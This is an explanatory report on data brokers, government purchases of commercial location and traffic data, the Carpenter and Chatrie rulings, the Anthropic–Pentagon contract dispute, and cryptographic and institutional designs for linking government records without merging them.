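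Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* puts the fine for ignoring a request at $200 per person per day, so a broker that ignored all 550,000 requests could owe $110 million for a single day. The fines so far have been much smaller, and mostly for failing to register. Rutan's *California Data Broker Developments* lists penalties of $116,490, $52,400 and $36,400 between August and early September 2026.

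Three gaps would matter to Joyce if she lived in California. First, the location company has her advertising ID but not her name. If she gave DROP only her email address, the company would find no match and keep the record of her phone at the demonstration. She could add her advertising ID, but this is optional and many people don't know where to find it. Second, the law exempts public records, so her party registration would stay in political firms' files. It also exempts data that she gave a company directly, such as the supermarket's record of her purchases. Third, a broker may opt her out instead of deleting her record. It must then stop selling or sharing the data but may keep them, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026).

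### Deleting data or restricting their use

Rules on later use depend on everyone who has a copy of the data obeying them. If 30 bidders receive Joyce's location and each has a 95% chance of obeying the exchange's terms, the chance that all of them obey is only about 21%. Her phone may send many bid requests a day. Regulators learn of violations late, if at all, and the case against Kochava took almost four years.

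Deletion works better when nobody can predict how the data will be used later. Mobilewalla could list the people at a past protest because it had kept records of people's movements, and it advertised more than five years of data. Under DROP, a broker that obtains Joyce's data again must delete it at its next check and may not sell it in the meantime, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*. A thief or an investigator with a subpoena would then find at most weeks of her movements instead of years.

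But brokers delete data after the auction, so deletion doesn't remove copies that advertisers or foreign companies have already received. It also protects only people who ask. The other 98% of Californians online remain in the files, so a buyer who wants a list of demonstrators would lose few names.

Withholding the data earlier would protect more people with less effort. If bid requests did not contain precise coordinates or a lasting identifier, losing bidders would have little worth keeping, and nobody would need to sign up for protection. Apple's requirement that apps ask before tracking people has this effect for users who refuse. Free apps would probably earn less from advertising. The audits suggest that advertisers would lose less than brokers' sales material implies, since choosing ads by the subject of a page can work better than using a purchased segment. The Meta experiment suggests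 that advertisers that rely on purchase data would lose more.

When data have to exist, restricting their use works better than withholding them. A credit file would be useless to lenders if borrowers could delete their unpaid debts, and the public needs access to voter rolls to check elections. The Fair Credit Reporting Act shows that restrictions on use can work reasonably well if the law names the permitted buyers, gives people a way to correct errors and lets them sue. There is no comparable reason for brokers to hold location trails from a weather app, so withholding those data protects people better than any promise about their later use.

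## How governments buy commercial data and targeted advertising

Government agencies buy personal data from brokers. American officials call this "commercially available information", meaning data that anyone can purchase. Police need a judge's approval to demand records of the movements of a person's phone from a phone company, but they can buy them from a broker with only a contract.

Governments also buy targeting itself, by paying advertising platforms to show messages to people whom the platforms pick out.

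### When location data need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to expect that the search will find evidence. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a bank.

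In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court refused to extend that rule to phone location records. Investigators had obtained records of the cell towers that a robbery suspect's phone had used. The court held that getting seven days of these records was a search, and it left open whether police could get records for a shorter period without a warrant.

The U.S. Supreme Court answered this question eight years later in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a geofence warrant, an order for data on every phone in an area, in this case within 150 meters of the bank. Google first supplied location records without names, then more records for a shorter list of phones, and finally the identities of three users. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of data was not a search, and that users had chosen to turn on Google's location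 history.

Six justices disagreed. Google could locate a phone to within about 20 meters and logged its location around 720 times a day, compared with 101 times a day in Carpenter's case. Justice Kagan wrote that even two hours of such data let officials see who attended a political rally. The court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was good enough.

Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020. In July 2025 it moved location histories from its servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants for them. This technical silo protects Google's users whatever the courts decide, but it doesn't cover the location data that other apps send to brokers.

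In both cases, police forced a company to hand over records. Agencies argue that a purchase is different because the seller is willing and anyone else could buy the same data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchases. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, describe ICE's further argument that location data tied to advertising IDs instead of phone numbers raises no Fourth Amendment concern. They call this spurious because a buyer can work out whose phone the data came from.

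Laperruque and Ringrose also argue that *Chatrie* undermines the distinction between demanding data and buying it. Kagan reasoned that people do not truly share their location with a company just by using their phones, and they see no reason why a payment should change that. This is persuasive for a weather app that passes on its users' movements. However, a court that wanted to exempt purchases could note that Kagan said the intrusion occurs when police "demand" the information. It could also note that Google's users consulted their location histories like a diary, while nobody consults a broker's file that way, although nobody consulted Carpenter's cell tower records that way either.

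The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars phone and email companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it lets them give records other than message content to private parties. The act doesn't cover most data brokers, so they can then sell those records to an agency.

Courts are unlikely to settle the question soon. Agencies keep purchases secret, so defendants rarely learn of one they could challenge, and the *Chatrie* warrant took seven years to reach a Supreme Court ruling. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, warns that without legislation, digital privacy protections may peak with that ruling.

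### What agencies have bought

In November 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that the broker X-Mode was collecting users' locations from Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and selling data to military contractors. US Special Operations Command separately confirmed that it had bought Locate X, a location tracking tool from another company, for operations abroad. These findings don't show that the military tracked any particular user of the prayer app. Muslim Pro said it would stop sharing data with X-Mode.

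Agencies have also bought records of internet traffic. In a letter that Wyden released in January 2024, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed that the agency buys "netflow" data, including data on purely domestic communications. Netflow records show which computers connected to each other, when, and how much data they exchanged, but not the content. They can still reveal that someone at a given internet address visited the website of a clinic or a crisis line. The director said that the NSA did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States.

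Domestic law enforcement agencies buy such data. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had broken privacy rules when they bought phone location data, and that a customs employee had used the data to track coworkers. In 2025, according to 404 Media, ICE bought access to a tool that can list the phones in an area and follow them to other places. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that local police could buy a similar service, Fog Reveal, for as little as $7,500 a year. A small department could afford that and use it to list the phones at Joyce's demonstration without asking a judge.

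In 2023, the FBI's then director said the bureau had stopped buying location data derived from advertising. His successor, Kash Patel, told a Senate hearing in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercially available information in ways consistent with the Constitution. Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance* treats this as confirmation that the FBI buys location data, but Patel did not specify what kinds of information the bureau buys.

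A panel of advisers to the director of national intelligence assessed the risks of buying commercial data in a January 2022 report, which her office published in June 2023. The panel found that purchased data had clear intelligence value, but warned that it could increase the government's view into private lives to levels that "may exceed our constitutional traditions or other social expectations". One of its examples was using phone location or advertising records to identify everyone who had attended a protest.

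The panel also found that the agencies did not fully know what data they were buying, and recommended that they begin by cataloging it. Privacy Act notices may not provide this information, because a purchased file of advertising IDs contains no names and an agency may see no need to publish a notice about it.

### Arguments for and against buying

The security argument for government purchases is that the data are already on the market. In 2023 the Pentagon's intelligence chief, Ronald Moultrie, told Senator Ron Wyden that he knew of no American law requiring a court order for information that foreign adversaries, companies and private individuals could buy just as easily. On this view, a ban on government purchases would deny the FBI information about Americans that foreign intelligence services and hedge funds could still buy.

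Purchased data is also useful before investigators have probable cause. Internet traffic records can reveal a foreign hacker in American networks before investigators know which machine to ask about, and the NSA says it uses these records to defend military contractors. My Privacy Blog quotes Patel as saying that purchases have "led to some valuable intelligence". The government has not published how many cases depended on purchased data, so outsiders can't check how much a warrant rule would hinder investigations.

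Civil liberties groups reply that the government, unlike a hedge fund, can arrest people. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* reports an analogy from Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says nobody would call it constitutional if police without a warrant paid a landlord $100 for a spare key and walked into a tenant's home. The analogy is imperfect because a landlord has no right to sell entry to the home, while a broker often has a legal right to sell its data. It works better against the claim that payment removes the need for a warrant.

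The fact that adversaries can buy the data is also a reason to restrict sales to everyone, which would protect soldiers as well as demonstrators. Police can already act without a warrant in an emergency, such as a kidnapping. A warrant rule for Americans' data might not burden intelligence agencies much either. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2021 that its analysts had searched purchased location data on American phones only five times in two and a half years.

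Searches to find an unknown suspect are the harder cases. Purchased data help an agency most when it has no name to put in a warrant application, because it can use the data as a second source to shorten a list of a million people. These searches also expose the largest number of innocent people. A warrant rule that allowed purchases about named suspects but forbade buying lists of everyone at a place would prevent most of the selection that the 2022 panel worried about, though investigators would lose some leads in unsolved crimes.

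### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 this gap in the law became the subject of a contract dispute. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

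In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace these terms with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI changes surveillance in ways existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The surveillance at issue included analyzing data that the government can buy. In a staff memo that the news site The Information published in March, Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company dropped a phrase about analyzing bulk acquired data. The agencies read the law as allowing each purchase, so permission for "all lawful uses" would cover any profiles that a model built from the data.

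According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the Pentagon "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and that such surveillance is illegal. Both sides could be right under their own definitions of mass surveillance. Wiretapping the population would be illegal, but no statute clearly forbids an agency to buy records on the population and use a model to read them.

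The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having a say in military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations. His under secretary, Emil Michael, said the company had proposed that officials call it in real time to ask for an exception to its terms. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues that commanders can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That concern is reasonable when a model is already built into weapons or planning systems.

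More than an hour before Hegseth's deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Congress created that label to keep out suppliers that might sabotage military systems. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours. After criticism, it amended the agreement to rule out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. In May the Pentagon made deals with eight other companies.

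Courts have ruled differently in the lawsuits. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, with Michael writing on March 4 that the two sides were "very close". In a separate case over a designation under a different statute, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

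On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Samuel Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Neither court was deciding whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyze purchased data on Americans, so a final ruling for either side would leave that question open.

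### How well a supplier's terms work

A supplier's usage terms are a weak legal silo because the customer can refuse to sign the contract. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not force the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. His January memorandum requires "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

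Suppliers' terms are also hard to enforce. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude, and cannot change the model or shut it down once it is installed, so the company would learn of a breach only from an official, a leak or a news report. OpenAI's amended terms forbid "deliberate" tracking, so an agency could say it had collected data on Americans while looking for someone else. An agency could also avoid suppliers' terms by running an open-weight model.

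Terms like these can still have some effect. They give a cautious official a reason to refuse an order, and they give the company grounds to end the contract if it learns of a breach. Anthropic's refusal also led the two sides to argue publicly about bulk purchases, which agencies usually make without announcing them. But the company lost its federal business for a time as a result, and other suppliers will remember that when they negotiate.

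Contracts that allow "all lawful uses" would protect people better if the law were clearer. If Congress banned bulk purchases of Americans' data, every such contract would exclude those purchases without any supplier having to insist on it.

### Rules on purchases

The main federal rules are internal. In May 2024 the director of national intelligence issued a framework for how intelligence agencies handle commercially available information. It classes some of this information as sensitive, including large amounts of identifiable data on Americans and data on their health, religion or political opinions. Before an agency acquires sensitive data, it must record why it needs the data, where they came from and what the privacy risks are. It must also limit who can search the data and report on its holdings each year.

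The framework makes purchases easier to audit, but it requires no warrant and lets agencies approve their own purchases. It covers the 18 intelligence agencies, but not ICE's deportation officers or local police departments. Any successor to the director who issued it can withdraw it without a vote in Congress. A president can also revoke the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI and the framework due to follow it.

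Two bills would go further. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records from brokers if they would need a court order to demand them. The House passed it by 219 to 199 in April 2024, over the Biden administration's objections, but the Senate never voted on it. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would limit purchases and require warrants for some intelligence searches. Its backers include Wyden, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, according to Proton, an encrypted email company that supports the bill.

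Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Administrations of both parties have opposed such legislation, which is one reason a change of president alone may not end the purchases. In 2025, Montana became the first state to bar its police from buying data that would otherwise require a warrant. Its law doesn't bind federal agents working in the state.

### The lapse of Section 702

Reformers have the best chance of passing a purchase ban if they attach it to a law that the intelligence agencies badly want. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Agencies also collected messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI could search those messages for Americans' communications without a warrant.

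Congress let Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapse on June 12, 2026, when the House left for recess without renewing it (Michigan Public, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). Collection continues for now because orders already in force remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date of that approval as March 17, 2027.

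After that date, agencies would generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025, far more than a court could review one by one. The same article reports that FBI searches for Americans' messages fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, which the official report called a slight increase.

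The lapse of Section 702 doesn't affect government purchases of commercial data, which never depended on that law. The lapse may encourage them. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to look for other ways to collect intelligence on targets it might lose. Commercial data could fill a small part of that gap, though it rarely contains the text of messages.

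Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees joined Republicans in seeking a renewal before the new Congress, with its Democratic majorities, meets in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported on November 18 that the plan was to put the renewal in the annual defense bill, whose text negotiators had not yet settled. On November 12, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups wrote to oppose the plan. They asked Congress to require a court order for searches of Americans' messages and to stop agencies from avoiding such orders by buying data. EPIC has made both requests too. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

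If the FBI needed a court order only to read someone's emails to a cousin abroad, agents would have an obvious way around the rule. They could still buy records of where the sender's phone had been and perhaps which websites the sender had visited.

### Renting an audience instead of buying data

A government can target people without holding any data itself by paying an advertising platform to find them, as companies do. *Influence government* (Collier, Flynn and colleagues, 2022) describes British government departments and police forces using commercial platforms to change behavior, often by choosing recipients based on their interests, location or recent activity.

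The campaigns had different aims. A fire safety campaign used smart speakers to reach people whose shopping suggested they had bought candles. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, bought ads on Facebook and Instagram to discourage migrants in France and Belgium from crossing the Channel in small boats, targeting them by language and location. The National Crime Agency bought Google ads that appeared when young people in Britain searched for services that knock websites offline for a fee. The ads warned them that using such a service is a crime.

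The evidence of an effect is strongest for the Google campaign. *Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, compared attacks on British targets with attacks elsewhere. During the roughly six months of advertising, from late 2017 to mid-2018, attacks in Britain stopped growing while attacks in the United States continued to rise. The ads were a cheap alternative to arresting teenagers. But the campaign was not a randomized experiment, and other police operations took place in the same period, so the ads may not account for the whole difference.

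Little is known about whether the other campaigns changed people's behavior. Agencies usually measure how many people saw or clicked on an ad, which doesn't show whether anyone put out a candle or stayed in France. Small-boat arrivals rose from about 8,500 in 2020 to about 28,500 in 2021, so the Home Office's ads did not stop the increase, though arrivals might have been higher without them.

The National Crime Agency probably benefited more from choosing the right people than from its wording. It reached people while they were looking for an illegal service, without having a file on any of them. A search someone has just made can be more useful for choosing whom to warn than a profile assembled from several agencies' records.

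A government could use the same method to discourage voting in districts that favor the opposition, or to frighten people who search for a lawyer. In 2023 the European Commission used political and religious interests to choose its audience on X, which shows that officials will use sensitive categories when a platform offers them. Collier, Flynn and colleagues were concerned that the public has few ways to learn which messages the state is sending to whom. Critics can see a leaflet or television ad, but normally only the chosen recipients see a targeted ad, unless the platform publishes an archive.

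Targeted advertising has one limit that purchased data lack. The platform normally reports only totals, so the agency can send Joyce a message without learning who she is, and it can't arrest her or stop her benefits because of an ad. This limit weakens if she clicks, because the agency's website can record her internet address, and it disappears if the agency starts with a list of names. For example, a benefits office could upload its recipients' email addresses to Facebook and reach them there without receiving any records from the platform.

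## Linking records without merging them

Keeping records apart causes problems, including missed benefits and undetected fraud, even when nobody abuses the records. Several designs can reduce these problems without putting all the records in one file.

### What separation costs

The most familiar drawback of separate records is duplicate paperwork. A 2017 study for Germany's National Regulatory Control Council, which advises the government on red tape, estimated that modern, connected registers would save citizens 84 million hours a year, about one per resident. Public offices would save €3.9 billion. These are forecasts, and a Bundestag bill that quoted them warned that they did not fully apply to it.

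The evidence on missed benefits is better. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo ran a randomized trial with about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were on Medicaid but not receiving food aid, although they probably qualified. Within nine months, 6% of those who weren't contacted had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got a letter and 18% of those who also got help with the application. The state could find these people because it held both the Medicaid and food aid lists.

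In one measured example of fraud prevention, the Treasury checked payments against death records for five months and prevented or recovered $31 million. Nobody can count the studies that silos have blocked, but linked records have made large studies possible. Researchers in Denmark joined vaccination and diagnosis records for 657,461 children and found no higher risk of autism after the measles vaccine.

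*Connecting data to enable modern digital government* (Durkee, Gaydhani and Richards, 2026) describes a project in Britain, launched in June, that explores how to connect the information different services hold about young children so that the children get help before starting school.

### Which goals need a merged file

These goals require much less data to move than a merged file would contain.

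| Goal | What one office has to learn from another |
|---|---|
| Fewer forms | One fact about one person who has applied for something |
| Fewer missed benefits | Which people on its own list are missing from the other list |
| Less fraud of a known kind | Which claimants are on a list that rules them out, such as a list of deaths |
| Research | Statistics calculated from linked records, without names |

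Merged files have an advantage when investigators don't yet know what they are looking for. An analyst who can search everything may notice that forty claimants at four agencies share a bank account. An official with the same access could also compile a list of demonstrators who take medicine for depression.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, makes a similar distinction in its July 2026 guide *What Is a Database?* According to MeriTalk, the group accepts that limited, targeted sharing can reduce paperwork and prevent fraud. It defines consolidation as "mingling and combining data from multiple different sources" so that someone can view or analyze them as a whole, and considers this risky whatever the purpose. The guide's recommended safeguards include a clearly defined purpose, as little data as possible and a procedure for correcting errors, according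 to StateScoop's *Governments must consider risks to privacy, civil rights before consolidating data*.

The guide compares two ways to consolidate. In a warehouse, agencies copy their records into one database. In a federated system, each agency keeps its own database and lets others search it. The British Government Digital Service (GDS) recommends the federated approach because it keeps the targets for hackers small and dispersed. The American guide warns that a federated system can do much of what a central database does and so raises similar concerns. Both are right, because they address different threats. Keeping records in separate databases limits what a hacker can steal in one breach, but does little to restrict an official who has permission to search them all.

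### Austria's sector identifiers

Austria gives each sector of government a different identifier for the same person. The technical documentation of ID Austria, the country's electronic identity system, describes the calculation:

1. The central register of residents gives each person a register number, which agencies may not use to identify people in electronic procedures.
2. The source number authority, a government body, encrypts the register number with a secret key that only it knows. The result is the person's source number.
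3. The authority adds a code for the sector, such as health or finance, to the source number and hashes the combination. The result is the sector identifier.

In short:

source number = Encrypt(register number, secret key)

sector identifier = Hash(source number followed by sector code)

If Joyce Hadley lived in Vienna, her tax office and her public health insurer would identify her by two unrelated strings of characters. A thief with both files could not match them by identifier, and neither office could calculate the other's string from its own. Identifiers for private companies are calculated with the company's registration number instead of a sector code, so two shops would also have different identifiers for her.

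The secret key in step 2 is essential. Austria has only about nine million residents, so if the authority hashed register numbers directly, anyone with a list of them could hash every number with every sector code in seconds and undo the separation. Hashed email addresses have the same weakness.

When an office has to exchange information about a person with another sector, the authority gives it that sector's identifier for the person in encrypted form. Only the other sector can decrypt it. *The Austrian E-Government Act* (Austrian Federal Law Gazette, 2004) also requires the encryption to mix in data that vary, so that the encrypted string does not itself become a common number.

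Sector identifiers leave names, birth dates and addresses in the files, and these details can link files almost as well as a Social Security number, as the Texas voter records showed. The Austrian scheme therefore protects records well only if the offices also remove these details or keep them separately.

Austria's best-known failure came from a directory in the same identity system, a supplementary register of businesses and other bodies that were not in the main company or association registers. Its public website showed the birth dates and addresses of the people who represented them, including many self-employed people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, applicants for emergency aid needed a number from this register, and searches rose to several thousand a day at peak times. According to the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the notes to a later bill, the ministry took the site offline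 after public criticism. The website had published these details from the start, as the rules provided, and no cryptography had failed.

The scheme is also hard to copy. Germany considered it in 2020, but the government judged it too complex for an administration spread over thousands of state and local offices. In 2021 the country instead passed a law making the tax number an identifier across many registers. The Constitutional Court had warned about a uniform personal identifier in 1983, and German critics have questioned whether the law is constitutional.

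### Estonia's logged queries

Estonia took nearly the opposite approach. Every database uses the same personal code, so stolen files would be easy to join. The protection comes from leaving each database with its owner and recording who asks for what. The exchange layer, X-Road, has run since 2001 and carried almost 986 million requests in 2018, according to e-Estonia, a site that promotes the country's digital services. A request works in four steps:

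1. An office's computer asks another office's database for particular facts about one person.
2. The owner's server checks whether the office has permission to make that kind of request, and answers it.
3. Servers at both ends sign and time-stamp the exchange and keep a record of it.
4. The person logs in to the state portal and sees who looked at the data, when and for what purpose, as Plantera explains in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*.

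The fourth step depends on each database owner. The Information System Authority's *Data tracker* explains that owners must build their own connection to the service, so the portal can't show queries to a database that lacks one.

The tracker has exposed misuse. People found queries they could not explain, such as ones from doctors they had not visited for some time. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* traced these to automatic queries that many institutions' systems were sending without a legal basis. The software was requesting more data than it needed, and nobody had singled out the people who complained. An official auditing individual employees might never have noticed the problem.

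Individual misuse has drawn small penalties. In August 2020 the data protection authority fined a police officer €48 for private searches of a police database (Enforcement Tracker, *Police Officer*) and a health worker €56 for the same conduct in a health database (Enforcement Tracker, *Health care worker*). *Protect your client, employee, and yourself*, by the law firm NJORD, warns that employers also risk a fine if nothing stops staff from opening records they don't need.

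Access logs can expose insiders who misuse records. In 2018 the log at a hospital in The Hague showed that 85 employees had opened a television personality's medical file without needing to. The Dutch regulator fined the hospital €460,000, partly because it had not checked its logs regularly.

Logs record a theft but don't prevent it. *Estonia arrests hacker who stole 286K ID scans from govt database* reports that a man used a flaw in a government service to download the identity photos of 286,438 people, more than a fifth of the population. Officials noticed an unusual number of queries and police arrested him, but only after he had downloaded the photos.

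Officials with broad permissions could look up the whole population. Estonia has roughly 1.3 million residents, so querying ten databases about each of them would take 13 million requests. At the 2018 rate, X-Road handles that many in about five days. A government could thus rebuild a merged file from separate databases without moving a server, unless the database owners enforce a limit on how many people one office may look up.

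Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports a scandal in Estonia over officials' unauthorized access to people's bank accounts, which led the Ministry of Justice to plan an audit. The Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, who reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, also warned that a "super-database" proposed by the country's Financial Intelligence Unit might be unconstitutional, and argued that personal data should stay decentralized.

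### Private set intersection

Suppose a health insurance agency wants to know which of its members don't receive food aid, so that it can write to them. It doesn't need the food aid agency's list, only a yes or no for each of its own members. Private set intersection is a family of cryptographic methods that provide this. One common version works as follows:

1. Both agencies convert each Social Security number into a large number with the same public hash function. Call the result for one person *h*.
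2. The health agency chooses a secret number *a*, raises each *h* to the power *a*, and sends the results to the food aid agency.
3. The food aid agency raises these to its own secret power *b* and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own list, raised to the power *b* and shuffled.
4. The health agency raises that second list to the power *a* and looks for equal values.

The same person produces the same value on both sides because the order of the powers doesn't matter, so (h^a)^b = (h^b)^a. Each step keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime, which makes it impractical to work back to *h*. In a toy example with the prime 23, h = 4, a = 3 and b = 5, raising 4 to the power 3 and then to the power 5 leaves a remainder of 3, and so does using 5 first and then 3.

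The health agency learns which of its members are on the food aid agency's list and how long that list is. The food aid agency learns only how many people the health agency asked about. Exchanging plain hashes would reveal far more, since there are only a billion possible Social Security numbers and either agency could hash them all.

Google has used a related method to measure how much people who saw an ad later spent in shops, without exchanging customer lists with the shops. Government use is rarer, but in a more ambitious 2015 study, Estonian statisticians compared about ten million tax records with half a million education records to find out whether students who work graduate late. Software split every value into random pieces and sent them to three servers, each run by a different organization. The servers linked the records and calculated the statistics without revealing any record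 to the organizations or producing a merged file that anyone could read.

Private set intersection hides everything except the overlap between two lists, but the overlap may be all an abuser wants. Police could enter a list of people at a demonstration and learn which of them take medicine for depression. An agency that entered the whole population would get the other side's entire list, and one that entered a single name would learn whether that person is on it. The other side can't detect this because the method hides the names from it, so someone else has to check the lists before the calculation starts.

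Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it announced that iPhones would use private set intersection to compare photos uploaded to its cloud with a database of known child abuse images. Security researchers pointed out that users could not see what was in the database, so a government might pressure the company to add political images. Apple paused the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022.

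### Differential privacy

Researchers and planners often need only statistics, but exact statistics can expose individuals. Suppose Joyce drives a school bus, and her insurer publishes that 12 school bus drivers in her county take medicine for depression. Someone who already knows which of the other drivers take it can work out whether Joyce does too.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, limits what such a person can learn. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

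Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

No result may be much more likely with Joyce's record than without it. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely a result may be, and a smaller ε gives more protection.

Adding random noise from a bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution, with a scale of 1/ε, is enough to protect a count. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the published figure falls within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. The insurer might publish 9 or 15 instead of 12. Any result is at most e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely if Joyce takes the medicine as if she doesn't. A snoop who started at even odds that she takes it could therefore become at most 62% sure that she does.

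An error of 6 ruins a count of 12 but hardly affects a count of 12,000, so the method suits large groups. Each published statistic also weakens the protection. Ten such statistics about the same people have a combined ε of up to 5, which could raise the snoop's certainty to 99%. A data holder therefore has to set a limit on total ε and stop publishing once it is reached.

The Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 results after testing an attack on its own 2010 tables. Staff reconstructed individual records from the published figures, linked them to commercial data, and confirmed the identities of about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that chance could explain much of the reconstruction's apparent success, and users of small-area data complained about the noise that differential privacy added. Alabama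 sued unsuccessfully to stop the Bureau from using it.

The bureau set a total ε of about 19.6, under a slightly looser definition, for the data that states use to draw electoral districts. That total alone allows a ratio of more than 300 million to one, which guarantees very little. But the bureau spread the budget over many tables, so each figure has stronger protection than the total suggests.

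Adding noise to statistics protects people from readers of the statistics but not from whoever holds the original records, so it would not have stopped the Census Bureau from handing over names in 1943.

### Who holds the keys

Each of these designs leaves someone able to undo it, and in government that person usually works for the executive. Austria's 2004 act gave the secret key to the Data Protection Commission, an independent regulator, though the Interior Ministry supplied the computing. The minister for digitalization and business took over that role on December 28, 2018. According to the parliamentary notes, the ministry continued the regulator's practice unchanged.

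According to JUSLINE's *§ 7 E-GovG Stammzahlenregisterbehörde*, the law still lets the minister use the Interior Ministry, which also runs the register of residents and oversees the police, to do the calculations. Under *§ 12 E-GovG Schutz der Stammzahl natürlicher Personen*, also on JUSLINE, the authority can calculate identifiers without the person's involvement in the cases the law allows. Two ministries in one cabinet therefore control everything needed to join Austria's files by identifier. No public evidence suggests that they have done so, but a government that wanted to would face only legal obstacles, and any request for permission would go to its own ministries.

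A better arrangement splits the key. Cryptographers can divide it into five shares so that any three recreate it and any two reveal nothing. A court, a regulator, the parliament's auditor and two other bodies could each hold one. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of pressuring any one holder into cooperating, and each holder decides independently. Its chance of getting the key is 30% if one body holds the whole key, about 16% if it needs three of the five shares, and about 0.2% if it needs all five.

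Requiring all five would also let one careless holder lock everyone out by losing a share. The calculation fails if one minister appoints all the holders, because whatever persuades one will probably persuade the rest. Split keys failed in Germany's Luca app because both holders cooperated. Key holders need to be required to examine each request, have enough time to do so, and answer to different people.

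### Making a silo hard to undo

Logs need the same independence, because an agency that misuses the data can delete the evidence if it also keeps the log. A hash chain makes such tampering detectable. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry alters every later hash. If the agency sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every day, it can't change earlier entries undetected. The overseer in Congress that Trahan's office proposes could play this role. A chain can't reveal a query that the system never logged, and once someone has copied a database, searches of the copy leave no trace in the original log.

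Deletion deadlines reduce the data a later government inherits. Records should be deleted quickly, but logs should be kept much longer because abuse often comes to light years afterward. Estonia has no general retention period for logs, according to *Answer to request*, which Keppi (2025) wrote on behalf of the data protection authority. The law governing each database determines how long its logs are kept, so one office's evidence may be deleted before another's.

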